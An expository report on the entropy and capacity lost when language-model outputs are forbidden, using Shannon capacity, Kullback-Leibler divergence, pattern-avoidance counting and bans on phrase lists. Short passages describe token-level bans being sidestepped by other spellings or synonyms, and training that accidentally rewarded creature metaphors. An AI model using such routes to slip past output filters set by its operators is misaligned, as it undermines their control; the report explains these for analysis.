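# The entropy cost of forbidding output sequences in language models

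## What does it mean to forbid outputs, and what is entropy?

A language model is a computer program that generates text one piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from a weighted list of possible continuations, so repeating a request usually produces a different answer. The people who build and run these models often forbid some outputs, such as a swear word or instructions for making a poison. Each ban removes some possible texts, and this report is about how much of the model's variety is lost as a result.

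By late April 2026, OpenAI's coding assistant Codex had a standing instruction that read "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals", with an exception for requests that clearly call for them. Willison (2026) reproduced the instruction, which OpenAI had posted publicly, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* also reported on it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that ChatGPT wrote "goblin" 175% more often once the company had released GPT‑5.1, because training had accidentally rewarded metaphors with creatures in them. Few users will miss these words, but it is not obvious how to measure what such an instruction takes away, or whether the amount is small.

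Claude Shannon answered a similar question exactly in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), where he calculated how much information a telegraph line can carry when certain sequences of signals are forbidden. Comparing his case with language models requires a few definitions.

### How a language model assigns probability to a text

The pieces are tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. Given the prompt and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole output $y_1 \dots y_N$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

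$$P(y_1 \dots y_N \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(y_t \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

Suppose "small" has probability 0.5 as the first token, "goblin" has probability 0.2 after "small", and the text ends after "goblin" with probability 0.9. The complete output "small goblin" then has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09.

A text's ending has its own token, the end-of-sequence symbol, which shares the probability at each step with all the other tokens. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a system that only predicts next symbols can put some of its probability on texts that never stop. If it doesn't, the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1, and we can ask how widely the model spreads that probability among them.

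### Entropy, entropy rate and branching factor

An outcome with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information: one bit for heads on a fair coin, three bits for a one-in-eight event. Entropy is the average information in a random output:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

Shannon's example is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. The maximum for four letters is 2 bits, reached when all four are equally likely. Two to the power of the entropy is the effective number of outputs. Here it is 2^1.75, or about 3.4, which means the source has as much variety as about 3.4 equally likely letters.

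By the chain rule, the entropy of the whole output is the sum, over the steps, of the average entropy of the next token given the ones before it. For example, a model might start with "yes" or "no" at even odds, then have four equally likely continuations after "no" and only one after "yes". The total entropy is 1 + ½·2 + ½·0 = 2 bits. Five different outputs are possible, but the effective number is four because the single output that starts with "yes" has half of the probability.

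Long texts carry more total information than short ones, so the more useful figure is often the entropy per token. The lecture notes *Information Theory*, from Graz University of Technology, define the entropy rate as a limit:

$$h = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} H(X_1, \dots, X_n)$$

Shannon's source chooses each letter independently, so its entropy rate $h$ is again 1.75 bits per letter. It can produce 2^200 different sequences of 100 letters. Shannon proved that, for most purposes, a long output of $N$ symbols can be treated as one of $2^{hN}$ roughly equally likely sequences. For 100 letters, that is 2^175 sequences, or about one in 34 million of those possible. The rest can still occur, but their total probability is very small.

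The branching factor, $B = 2^h$, is two to the power of the entropy rate and gives the effective number of choices for each next token. A branching factor of 4 is 2 bits per token, and a branching factor of 1 means the text is entirely predictable. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, applied the measure to language models. They averaged over outputs of finite length and estimated the entropy from samples, because nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts. At the start of an answer, they found branching factors as high as 12 (about 3.6 bits per token) in models that had only learned to predict text, and as low as 1.2 (about 0.26 bits) in versions with further training as assistants.

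### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Two models can have the same entropy and write entirely different things. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time is exactly as predictable as one that lands tails 90% of the time. To measure how far a distribution has moved, rather than how spread out it is, information theorists use the Kullback-Leibler divergence of a distribution $Q$ from a distribution $P$:

$$D(Q \parallel P) = \sum_x Q(x) \log_2 \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

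The relative entropy of $Q$ from $P$ is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outputs drawn from $Q$ with a code designed for $P$. For a fair coin measured against one with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, *Information Theory* gives 1 − ½ log₂ 3, or about 0.21 bits. Swapping the coins gives about 0.19 bits, so the order matters.

The order of comparison matters a great deal for bans. The divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is infinite if $Q$ gives some output a positive probability and $P$ gives it zero. The divergence of the old model's output distribution from the new one is therefore infinite if a ban removes anything the old model could write, however rare. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is finite as long as the ban only removes or reweights texts that were already possible. This second divergence, measured in bits, is the divergence cost of a ban.

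### What a ban can rule out

The forbidden set contains the outputs that a ban rules out, and all other outputs are allowed. People can mean different things by "never write that".

The smallest output a developer can forbid is a single token. To block the word "time", for example, a developer can use a setting in OpenAI's programming interface that adds a number to a token's score before the model samples. According to OpenAI's page on the setting, a value of −100 blocks the token in most cases. But the setting applies to tokens rather than text, and OpenAI warns in a newer version of that page that a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits into tokens. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *Gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 outputs non-English words when logit_bias is set*, a user banned the two tokens that make up "Hello World" and asked a model to say the phrase. The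 model produced "hello, world!" from other tokens. The user banned those as well, and the model produced "Hello World" again in yet another spelling.

That user wanted a pattern ban, a rule that a given sequence may not occur anywhere in the output. For example, a newspaper might ban the phrase "at the end of the day" from its copy but still allow the six words in other combinations. A response ban is narrower because it applies only to complete responses. A shop might forbid its customer-service program to send "I don't know." as the entire reply but allow that sentence within a longer one.

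Other bans forbid a meaning. A quiz program that must not give away the answer has to avoid every wording of it, including wordings that nobody has listed. Word lists enforce such bans poorly because they can block legitimate text and still miss many paraphrases. When OpenAI searched its training data for the creature habit, most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) describes tests in which a program blocks likely tokens at the start of words. In ordinary language, models can get around the block with synonyms and roundabout phrasing, but they almost never can in computer code, because its keywords rarely have synonyms.

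The same work gives a reason not to treat tokens as if they were words. On 100 school mathematics questions, blocking tokens in the middle of words cut accuracy to between 1% and 5% in all four model families. Gemma‑3‑12B fell to 1%, yet kept 81% accuracy under much heavier blocking at word beginnings. These figures measure accuracy, not variety, but they make it plausible that two bans that look similar in size can do very different amounts of damage.

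### How to enforce a ban

Masking happens while the model is writing. When a token would complete a forbidden sequence, the program sets that token's probability to zero and rescales the others so they sum to 1. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask removes the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The −100 setting is a common example, as is software that makes a model fill in a form correctly by masking every token that would break the format.

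Another approach is to let the model finish, check the text, and draw again if the text is forbidden. An app that writes birthday verses could do this whenever a filter finds a swear word. Repeating this until a text passes amounts to exact conditioning, which removes the forbidden outputs and scales up the probabilities of all the allowed ones by the same factor. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the defining property as a ratio. If one allowed text was three times as likely as another before the ban, it still is afterwards.

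Masking does not always have that property, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows with a counterexample. For example, if "small goblin" is forbidden, a mask acts only after the model has generated "small", and it moves the probability of "goblin" to whatever else can follow "small". Exact conditioning spreads that probability over all allowed texts, including those that begin differently.

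Training changes the model itself, so that it produces the unwanted outputs less often. For the goblins, OpenAI removed the reward that had favoured them and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. GPT‑5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it gave Codex a written instruction instead. Neither method is strictly a ban. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) explains that a mask removes continuations altogether, whereas prompts and fine-tuning only change their probabilities.

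Training can also affect outputs outside its target. The reward for creature metaphors applied only to a "Nerdy" personality that accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but OpenAI found that creature mentions rose by nearly the same relative amount during training in samples without that personality. This example involves a rewarded habit rather than a prohibition, but it would be surprising if prohibitions taught by the same methods never spread to allowed outputs.

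### Counting sequences and weighting them

Shannon's noiseless channel is a line that transmits symbols without error but accepts only certain sequences of them. The telegraph was the model for it. Its symbols are a dot, a dash, a space between letters and a longer space between words, and no space may follow another, since two letter spaces in a row would look the same as a word space. Shannon defined the capacity of such a channel as the growth rate of the number of allowed sequences:

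$$C = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{\log_2 N(T)}{T}$$

Here $N(T)$ is the number of different sequences that obey the rule and take a total time $T$ to send. The telegraph's capacity is 0.539 bits per unit of time. Without the rule about spaces, it would be about 0.597, so the rule reduces the capacity by roughly a tenth. When all symbols take equally long, the unit is bits per symbol, which is the natural one for tokens. Capacity loss is the capacity without a ban minus the capacity with it.

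This calculation doesn't use probabilities. Capacity is the highest entropy rate that any source can have under the rule. Shannon showed that one choice of probabilities reaches it, and *Maximum Entropy Rate of Markov Sources for Systems With Non-regular Constraints* (Böcherer, da Rocha and colleagues, 2008) extended this result to a much wider class of rules. An engineer designing a code can aim for those probabilities, but a language model learns its own from text, and these keep its entropy rate far below capacity. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens and no ban, the capacity is 15 bits per token, whereas a branching factor of 12 corresponds to 3.6 bits.

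So a count of allowed sequences and the entropy of a model are different quantities, and a ban can affect them differently. Shannon's four letters are enough to show it. Forbid one letter by exact conditioning, and call the entropy before the ban minus the entropy after it the entropy loss. In bits per letter:

| Forbidden letter | Its probability | Capacity loss | Entropy loss | Divergence cost |
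|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| D | 1/8 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Three letters remain in either case, so the capacity loss is the same. Forbidding the rare letter D lowers entropy more, because A then makes up four of every seven letters. Forbidding A leaves a more even mixture, so entropy falls less, but the distribution changes much more because A made up half of the original output.

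## How much capacity does a channel lose when one pattern is forbidden?

Banning a single letter only makes the alphabet smaller. Pattern bans take more work, because whether a symbol is allowed depends on the symbols before it. When all symbols take equally long to send, Shannon's definition of capacity becomes

$$C = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\log_2 N(n)}{n}$$

where $N(n)$ is the number of sequences of $n$ symbols that do not contain the forbidden pattern. With $q$ different symbols and no ban, $N(n) = q^n$ and the capacity is $\log_2 q$.

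### Binary sequences without "11"

Suppose the symbols are 0 and 1, and the rule forbids two 1s in a row. Three of the four sequences of length two obey it (00, 01 and 10), and so do five of the eight sequences of length three. Every longer allowed sequence ends either in 0 or in 01. The final 0 can follow any allowed sequence of $n-1$ symbols, and the final 01 can follow any allowed sequence of $n-2$ symbols. Therefore

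$$N(n) = N(n-1) + N(n-2)$$

which is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers. The counts run 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and reach 144 at ten symbols, where there would be 1,024 sequences without the ban. The ratio between neighbouring Fibonacci numbers approaches the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2 or about 1.618. Each further symbol thus multiplies the number of allowed sequences by about 1.618 instead of 2. The capacity is log₂ 1.618 = 0.694 bits per symbol, and the capacity loss is 0.306 bits.

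A graph gives the same answer in a form that works for other patterns. Draw one state for "the last symbol was 0" and another for "the last symbol was 1". From the first state both symbols are possible, and from the second only 0 is. Written as a matrix, with a 1 wherever the column's symbol may follow the row's, the graph is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entries of $A^n$ count the paths of $n$ steps through the graph, and they grow like $\lambda^n$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix stretches some vector without changing its direction. Here $\lambda$ solves $\lambda^2 = \lambda + 1$, which gives 1.618 again. In general, the capacity is $\log_2 \lambda$.

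For a pattern of $k$ symbols, the states are all the sequences of $k-1$ symbols, and the ban deletes one arrow between two of them. This graph can be very large: a three-token phrase from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need ten billion states. There is a shortcut for single patterns, but first we look at what kind of source uses all of the capacity.

### The source that reaches capacity

Capacity is an upper limit on the entropy rate because a source that obeys the rule can produce at most $N(n)$ sequences of length $n$. Its entropy is highest, at $\log_2 N(n)$ bits, when all of them are equally likely. Dividing this maximum by $n$ and letting $n$ grow gives the capacity. Böcherer, Mathar and colleagues (2009) proved this upper bound in *On the Capacity of Constrained Systems* for every kind of rule, including rules that no finite graph can describe.

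They also warn of a mistake that seems to break the bound. Suppose a source builds binary sequences from the chunks 0, 1 and 01, choosing each chunk independently. With suitable probabilities, its entropy is calculated as 1.27 bits per binary digit, although a digit can carry at most 1 bit. The calculation treats the chunk 01 and the chunk 0 followed by the chunk 1 as different outputs, but they produce the same sequence. Capacity per token has a similar weakness because it counts token sequences, and different token sequences can produce the same text, as with "Hello World".

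For rules with a connected graph, the source that reaches capacity is the Parry measure, named after the mathematician William Parry. It moves from state $i$ to state $j$ with probability

$$P_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{r_j}{\lambda\, r_i}$$

where $r$ is the vector that the matrix stretches by $\lambda$. The number $r_i$ measures how many continuations are open from state $i$ in the long run, so the source prefers symbols that leave it more room later. For sequences without 11, $r$ is (1.618, 1). After a 0, the source emits another 0 with probability 0.618 and a 1 with probability 0.382. After a 1 it always emits 0. Bóna, Maga and Richey (2026), in *Letter frequency in shifts of finite type with one forbidden word*, calculate that 1s make up 27.6% of its output.

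Only symbols that follow a 0 carry information. They make up 72.4% of the sequence and carry 0.959 bits each on average, so the entropy rate is 0.694 bits per symbol, which equals the capacity. A fair coin with a forced 0 after every 1 also obeys the rule, but its entropy rate is only 0.667 bits per symbol.

The Parry measure does better because 0.618 is 1/λ and 0.382 is 1/λ². Adding a 0 to a sequence multiplies its probability by 1/λ, and adding 10, which is twice as long, multiplies it by 1/λ². The probability of a sequence therefore depends on its length and on how it begins and ends, but not on what is in between. All allowed sequences of the same length are almost equally likely, as maximum entropy requires.

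### Counting with overlaps

In *String overlaps, pattern matching, and nontransitive games* (1981), Guibas and Odlyzko found that the number of sequences avoiding a pattern depends on how the pattern can overlap itself. An overlap length is a number $r$ such that the pattern's first $r$ symbols match its last $r$, so the full length always counts. The pattern 100010 has overlap lengths 6, its full length, and 2, because it begins and ends with 10.

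Odlyzko's *Enumeration of Strings* gives a short proof that uses only two ways of adding symbols to a sequence. Let $E(n)$ be the number of sequences of length $n$ in which the pattern occurs once, at the end.

Start with an allowed sequence of length $n$ and add any one of the $q$ symbols. The result is either still allowed, or has the pattern at its end and nowhere else:

$$q\,N(n) = N(n+1) + E(n+1)$$

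Now start again with an allowed sequence and add the entire pattern. The first complete copy may appear before the end, if the last symbols of the old sequence and the first few new ones happen to form it. Say that this copy is complete after $r$ of the new symbols. Its last $r$ symbols are then also the first $r$ symbols of the pattern, so $r$ must be an overlap length. Conversely, any sequence counted by $E(n+r)$ can be completed in this way exactly once. Hence

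$$N(n) = \sum_{r} E(n+r)$$

where the sum runs over the overlap lengths.

If $N(n)$ and $E(n)$ both grow like $\lambda^n$, the two equations combine into one for $\lambda$:

$$(q - \lambda)\,\varphi(\lambda) = 1, \qquad \varphi(t) = \sum_{r} t^{\,r-1}$$

The function $\varphi$ is the overlap polynomial, usually called the correlation or autocorrelation polynomial. For 11, the overlap lengths are 1 and 2, so $\varphi(t) = 1 + t$. The equation becomes $(2-\lambda)(1+\lambda) = 1$, or $\lambda^2 = \lambda + 1$, as before. We can handle a pattern of any length with a single equation instead of a large matrix.

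The same polynomial gives the expected waiting time for the pattern, which is the average number of random symbols, all equally likely and independent, up to and including its first complete appearance. The chance that it hasn't appeared after $n$ symbols is $N(n)/q^n$, and adding up these chances over all $n$ gives the expected waiting time $W$. Dividing the second counting equation by $q^n$ and adding up in the same way, we get

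$$W = \sum_{r} q^{\,r} = q\,\varphi(q)$$

With a fair coin, it takes 2 + 4 = 6 tosses on average to get two heads in a row. Getting heads followed by tails takes only 4 on average, because that pattern overlaps with itself only at its full length.

For a long pattern, $\lambda$ is very close to $q$, so replacing $\varphi(\lambda)$ by $\varphi(q)$ changes little. Then $q - \lambda$ is about $1/\varphi(q)$, and

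$$\ln q - \ln \lambda \approx \frac{1}{q\,\varphi(q)} = \frac{1}{W}$$

The left side is the capacity loss in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). To first order, forbidding a pattern reduces capacity per symbol by one nat divided by the expected waiting time.

The chance that random text has avoided the pattern for $n$ symbols shrinks like $(\lambda/q)^n$, so the capacity loss in nats is the rate at which random text runs into the pattern. If that happens about once every $W$ symbols, the loss is about $1/W$ nats. *Shifts of Finite Type Obtained by Forbidding a Single Pattern* (Chandgotia, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) points out the same link in dynamical systems with holes, where the rate at which trajectories fall into the hole is exactly the difference in entropy between the system with and without the hole.

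### Ten 1s against a 1 and nine 0s

The capacity lost depends on how the forbidden pattern overlaps itself, as two binary patterns of ten symbols show. Ten 1s in a row overlap themselves at every length from 1 to 10, so the expected waiting time is 2 + 4 + ... + 1,024 = 2,046 symbols. The estimated loss is 1/2,046 nats per symbol, or about 0.0007 bits. A 1 followed by nine 0s overlaps itself only at the full length of 10, so its expected waiting time is 1,024 symbols and the estimated loss is about 0.0014 bits per symbol, twice as much. Both estimates are within 1% of the exact values.

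Each pattern has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing at any given place in random text, but the runs of 1s come in clusters. After ten 1s, the next symbol has an even chance of completing another copy, and the one after that may complete a third, so the average cluster contains about two copies. Since both patterns appear equally often on average, clusters are about half as frequent as copies of the other pattern, and more sequences contain no run of ten 1s. A ban removes a sequence only once, however many copies it contains, so forbidding ten 1s in a row reduces capacity less than forbidding the other pattern.

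The first-order estimate is poor for very short patterns. For 11 it gives a loss of 0.24 bits instead of 0.306. For 10 it gives 0.36 bits, but the true loss is the full 1 bit. A sequence without 10 can only be a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s. There are only $n+1$ such sequences of length $n$, so the capacity is zero.

### Which patterns are cheapest to forbid

Chandgotia and colleagues combine earlier results to prove that, of two patterns of equal length, forbidding the one with the longer expected waiting time always leaves more capacity. It also leaves at least as many allowed sequences at every length, not just for very long texts. Forbidding either pattern reduces capacity by the same amount only if both have the same overlap lengths.

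The table applies this to binary patterns of four symbols. The last column is the share of 1s in a long sequence chosen at random from all those allowed.

| Forbidden pattern | Overlap lengths | Expected waiting time | Capacity loss (bits) | Share of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 30 | 0.053 | 43.4% |
| 1010 | 2, 4 | 20 | 0.087 | 50% |
| 1001 | 1, 4 | 18 | 0.099 | 49.4% |
| 1100 | 4 | 16 | 0.121 | 50% |
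| 1000 | 4 | 16 | 0.121 | 61.8% |

Forbidding a single pattern of a given length can reduce capacity by surprisingly few different amounts. *Perturbations of Shifts of Finite Type* (Lind, 1989) cites a count by Guibas and Odlyzko of the possible sets of lengths at which a pattern can overlap itself. For patterns of 50 symbols, there are only 2,240 such sets, whatever the size of the alphabet. The more than a thousand trillion binary patterns of that length therefore share 2,240 possible capacity losses. The loss is largest for patterns that overlap themselves only completely, which make up about 27% of all binary patterns, according to Bóna and colleagues.

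Bóna and colleagues state the ordering for patterns of any length, but it fails when the lengths differ. Nine 0s have an expected waiting time of 1,022 symbols, slightly less than the 1,024 for a 1 followed by nine 0s. Yet forbidding either pattern leaves the same capacity, as they note in the same paper for all pairs of this form. Forbidding the longer pattern allows nine 0s in a row only before the first 1. After that the two rules are identical, and the extra freedom at the start doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

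### How a ban shifts the frequency of symbols

Forbidding a pattern also changes how often its symbols appear elsewhere, even in a source that keeps as much variety as the rule permits. Forbidding 11 makes 1s less common, as one would expect. The effect of forbidding 1001 is less obvious because the pattern has as many 1s as 0s, but Bóna and colleagues found that it leaves 1s at 49.4% of the symbols.

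Overlaps again explain why allowed sequences contain more 0s than 1s overall. Two copies of 1001 can share a 1, as in 1001001, but they cannot share just a 0. The proof uses allowed sequences with one digit marked. It pairs each sequence that has a marked 1 with a different sequence that has a marked 0. The extra 0s come from sequences left without a partner, such as 1000001 with its middle 0 marked. More generally, the share of 1s is exactly one half if every piece of the pattern that two copies can share, including the whole pattern, contains equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The three mathematicians conjecture that this is the only way to get exactly one half.

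In the first version of their paper, they also conjectured that, among patterns of the same length, forbidding one with more 1s leaves fewer 1s in the output. Three readers found a counterexample with four symbols. For example, forbidding 1110 has the same long-run effect as forbidding 111 and leaves 38.2% 1s, whereas forbidding 1111 leaves 43.4%. A few months later the group, working with ChatGPT 5.6, found candidate counterexamples of at least 41 symbols that don't have this form, so the conjecture may fail even if patterns like 1110 are excluded as special cases. The rule holds for large families of patterns, including all those of the same length that overlap themselves only when fully aligned.

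Two patterns can reduce capacity equally when forbidden but have different effects on symbol frequencies. Forbidding 1100 leaves 0s and 1s equally common, while forbidding 1000 raises the share of 1s to 61.8%.

### How the loss shrinks with length

So far, the only rule has been the ban itself. Lind considered systems that already obey other rules, provided that it is possible to get from any state to any other. Let $\lambda$ be the growth rate before the new ban. There are two positive constants, $c$ and $d$, such that forbidding any sufficiently long pattern of $k$ symbols costs

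$$c\,\lambda^{-k} < \text{capacity loss} < d\,\lambda^{-k}$$

The constants depend on the system but not on the pattern. In ordinary binary text, where $\lambda$ is 2, each symbol added to the pattern roughly halves the loss, though overlaps can change the exact factor.

Lind gives a rough argument for the exponent. A graph that tracks the last $k$ symbols has about $\lambda^k$ states. Forbidding the pattern deletes one entry from the graph's matrix, and a small change to one entry changes the largest eigenvalue by about one part in $\lambda^k$. This isn't a proof, because a ban removes the entry completely and the eigenvectors change as the entry shrinks. Lind completes the argument with the overlap polynomial, which is never much smaller than its leading term at the relevant values.

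The Parry measure, which describes the most varied source, gives a long allowed pattern a probability proportional to λ^(−length), apart from a factor for its first and last symbols (Ramsey, 2022, *Perturbing Subshifts of Finite Type*). Forbidding a pattern therefore reduces capacity roughly in proportion to how often that source would have used it. Bans on many patterns at once are harder to analyse, but the exponential decay for a single pattern extends to some other kinds of system. *A note on the perturbations of subshifts* (2025) obtains it for S-gap shifts, binary systems in which only certain numbers of 0s may separate one 1 from the next.

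Engineers can use such results to design codes that start every codeword with a fixed marker and forbid the marker everywhere else, so that a receiver can tell where each codeword begins. A longer marker takes up more room, but forbidding it reduces capacity less. The best marker for codewords of 1,000 bits is about ten bits long, according to a theorem that Odlyzko reports.

### One phrase in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens

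A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a capacity of log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits per token. If a three-token phrase cannot overlap with itself, its expected waiting time in random text is 100,000³ = 10^15 tokens. Forbidding it reduces capacity by about 10^-15 nats per token. Over a million tokens, the total loss is about one billionth of a nat.

Overlaps, which doubled the waiting time in the binary example, make almost no difference here. A phrase that repeats one token three times has an expected waiting time only about one part in 100,000 longer than a three-token phrase with no overlap. The capacity loss depends mainly on the number of tokens in the pattern. Forbidding a single token reduces capacity by about 10^-5 nats per token, and each token added to the pattern makes the loss about 100,000 times smaller.

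All of this assumes that every token is equally likely at every step. Text generated this way would almost never contain "at the end of the day", so banning the phrase would reduce entropy very little. A model trained on newspaper copy gives the phrase far more probability, and the entropy it loses under the ban depends on the probabilities it has learned.

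## How does the loss grow when many sequences, or a whole meaning, are forbidden?

A blocklist may contain thousands of phrases, and a ban on giving away a quiz answer covers more wordings than anyone could list. The overlap polynomial is of little help with so many sequences. Ramsey tried to extend it to several patterns but got useful bounds only for two. For longer lists, a cruder method uses only the number of forbidden sequences of each length.

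### A weight for unfinished phrases

Suppose a writer adds one symbol at a time and wants to continue forever without completing any phrase on a forbidden list. In 2012 Joseph Miller found a simple condition on the list that guarantees this is possible. Pavlov (2019) sets out the proof in *On subshifts with slow forbidden word growth*.

The weight of a text measures how close it is to completing a forbidden phrase. Let β be a number between 1 and $q$, the number of symbols. Each forbidden phrase that the text has begun adds $\beta^{-r}$ to the weight, where $r$ is the number of symbols the phrase still needs. With β = 10, a phrase adds 0.01 when it needs two more symbols and 0.1 when it needs one. A completed phrase adds 1, so a text with a weight below 1 cannot end in a forbidden phrase.

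Now add a symbol. For each phrase in progress, exactly one of the $q$ symbols continues it, which multiplies its contribution by β. All other symbols break it off. The new symbol may also begin a phrase. If the old weight was $w$, the new weights for all $q$ choices add up to

$$\beta\Big(w + \sum_{f} \beta^{-|f|}\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the forbidden phrases $f$ and $|f|$ is the length of $f$. Miller's condition is that some β satisfies

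$$\beta\Big(1 + \sum_{f} \beta^{-|f|}\Big) \le q$$

If $w$ is below 1, the $q$ new weights total less than $q$, so at least one of them is below 1. The writer picks a symbol whose new weight is below 1 and repeats the procedure.

Rosenfeld and Shen (2025), in *Local obstructions in sequences revisited*, turn the proof into a game. Bob writes a text, and before each of his moves Alice forbids some continuations of what he has written so far. Bob can always keep writing if the total weight of the continuations she adds at each turn is small enough. The list of forbidden sequences therefore needn't be fixed in advance and can depend on what the text already contains.

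Miller proved only that an endless text exists. Rosenfeld (2022) showed in *Finding lower bounds on the growth and entropy of subshifts* that the same condition guarantees a capacity of at least log₂ β. The proof is a count like the one for single patterns. Adding any symbol to any allowed sequence of length $n$ gives $q\,N(n)$ sequences. Those that break the rule end in some forbidden phrase $f$, and deleting $f$ leaves an allowed sequence of length $n+1-|f|$. If the number of allowed sequences has grown by a factor of at least β at every earlier step, there are at most $\beta^{1-|f|}N(n)$ of these for each $f$. Hence

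$$N(n+1) \ge \Big(q - \sum_f \beta^{1-|f|}\Big) N(n) \ge \beta\,N(n)$$

The last step is Miller's condition rearranged.

For example, we can forbid one binary pattern of every length from five symbols up. The condition holds for β = 1.755, so the capacity is at least 0.81 bits per symbol. These infinitely many bans therefore reduce it by at most 0.19 bits per symbol, whichever patterns we choose.

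For a single pattern that overlaps itself only at its full length, Rosenfeld's inequality reduces to the overlap equation and the bound is exact. For patterns with other overlaps, the bound is too low, sometimes by a lot. For example, the method guarantees no capacity when the pattern 11 is forbidden, although the actual capacity is 0.694 bits.

### How many sequences are too many

If all the forbidden sequences have length $\ell$ and make up a small share of all sequences of that length, the capacity loss in nats per token is at most about that share.

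A list of ten-token phrases with 1,000 options at each position has 10^30 entries, far too many to store. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 ten-token sequences, so the list covers only one in 10^20 of them, and forbidding the entire list lowers the entropy by at most 1.4 × 10^-20 bits per token.

Ramsey's theorem covers systems that already obey other rules and have growth rate $\lambda$. If the number of forbidden phrases grows no faster than $\kappa^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the shortest phrase and $\kappa$ is below $\lambda$, the capacity loss tends to zero as $\ell$ grows. In the example, $\kappa$ is 1,000 and $\lambda$ is 100,000. Lind's theorem suggests the same result, because forbidding a single long phrase reduces capacity by about $\lambda^{-\ell}$, so forbidding $\kappa^{\ell}$ of them should reduce it by about $(\kappa/\lambda)^{\ell}$. Ramsey's proof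 averages Miller's weight over the continuations that the Parry measure would produce, and uses blocks of symbols instead of single ones. It gives a weaker rate than the estimate from Lind's theorem. For a fixed number of phrases, Ramsey's bound shrinks like $\ell^{-3/4}\lambda^{-\ell/8}$.

As κ approaches λ, the theorem still holds but takes effect only for very long phrases. With 99,000 options at each position, a list of ten-token phrases contains 90% of all ten-token sequences. The phrases must be about 690 tokens long for the list to contain only one in a thousand sequences of that length. For ten-token phrases, Rosenfeld's condition holds up to about 72,000 options per position. With that many options, the list contains about 4% of all ten-token sequences, and the loss is at most 0.15 bits per token.

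Beyond it, the number of forbidden sequences no longer settles the matter. Here are three ways to forbid a tenth of all ten-token sequences:

| Forbidden tenth | Capacity loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| Any ten tokens in a row from one set of about 79,400 tokens | 0.04 |
| A random tenth | 0.15 |
| One well-chosen sequence from each group of rotations | 16.6 (everything) |

The forbidden sequences in the top row cluster together, as runs of 1s did, so many texts contain none. The random case follows from a theorem in *Random subshifts of finite type* (McGoff, 2010). If each long sequence stays allowed with probability α, the capacity is very likely to be close to log₂(αλ), so the loss is close to log₂(1/α). The capacity reaches zero when only one sequence in λ stays allowed. *Pressure and escape rates for random subshifts of finite type* (McGoff, 2018) proves a related result for sources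 that favour some symbols over others. For α close to 1, the probability that such a source's output avoids a random ban for $n$ symbols shrinks roughly like $\alpha^n$.

In the bottom row, two sequences belong to the same group if they are rotations of each other, meaning that moving symbols from the front to the back turns one into the other, as with 001 and 010. *Random Cellular Automata and deBruijn Graphs* (2026) gives bounds that put the number of groups close to $q^{\ell}/\ell$ for a large alphabet. A text that repeats one sequence forever contains only that sequence's rotations, so ruling out every endless text requires forbidding at least one sequence from each group. Mykkeltveit proved that one from each group is enough if chosen well. *Achieving DNA Labeling Capacity with Minimum Labels through Extremal de Bruijn Subgraphs* (Hofmeister, Gruica and colleagues, 2024) draws on this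 result. An adversary who forbids 10% of the sequences can therefore remove all of the capacity, so Rosenfeld's guarantee, which ends at 4%, is not very far from the best possible.

### Patterns and whole responses

All these bans apply at every position in a text. A 200-token text contains 191 overlapping ten-token sequences. If a random half of all ten-token sequences are forbidden, each of the 191 has an even chance of being forbidden, so only about one text in 2^191 is still allowed. The loss is 191 bits, or nearly 1 bit per token.

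A response ban applies once. Forbid half of all equally likely 200-token responses, and the loss is 1 bit in total, or 0.005 bits per token. At 2,000 tokens it is 0.0005 bits per token. Elishco, Meyerovitch and Schwartz (2014) use a formula in *Semiconstrained Systems* that explains the difference:

$$C = \log_2 q + \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\log_2 p_n$$

Here $p_n$ is the probability that $n$ random symbols satisfy the rule. The formula uses an upper limit in case the ordinary limit doesn't exist. If $p_n$ stays at one half, the second term vanishes. Even a ban that allows only one response in a million removes just 20 bits in total and has no effect on capacity. A ban reduces capacity only if the share of texts it allows shrinks exponentially with their length, as generally happens with pattern bans.

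Response bans can do harm even when the loss per token looks negligible. Losing 1 bit halves the effective number of responses at any length, and someone who asks a model for a poem probably cares about how many different poems it could write.

### Paraphrases

A ban on a specific wording covers one sequence, or a few if variants in spacing and capitalization count separately. It easily meets Ramsey's condition because the number of forbidden sequences doesn't grow with length, but it leaves every paraphrase available. A ban on a meaning must cover the paraphrases too, and their number grows with length because each extra token adds choices. Whether it meets the condition depends on how fast that number grows.

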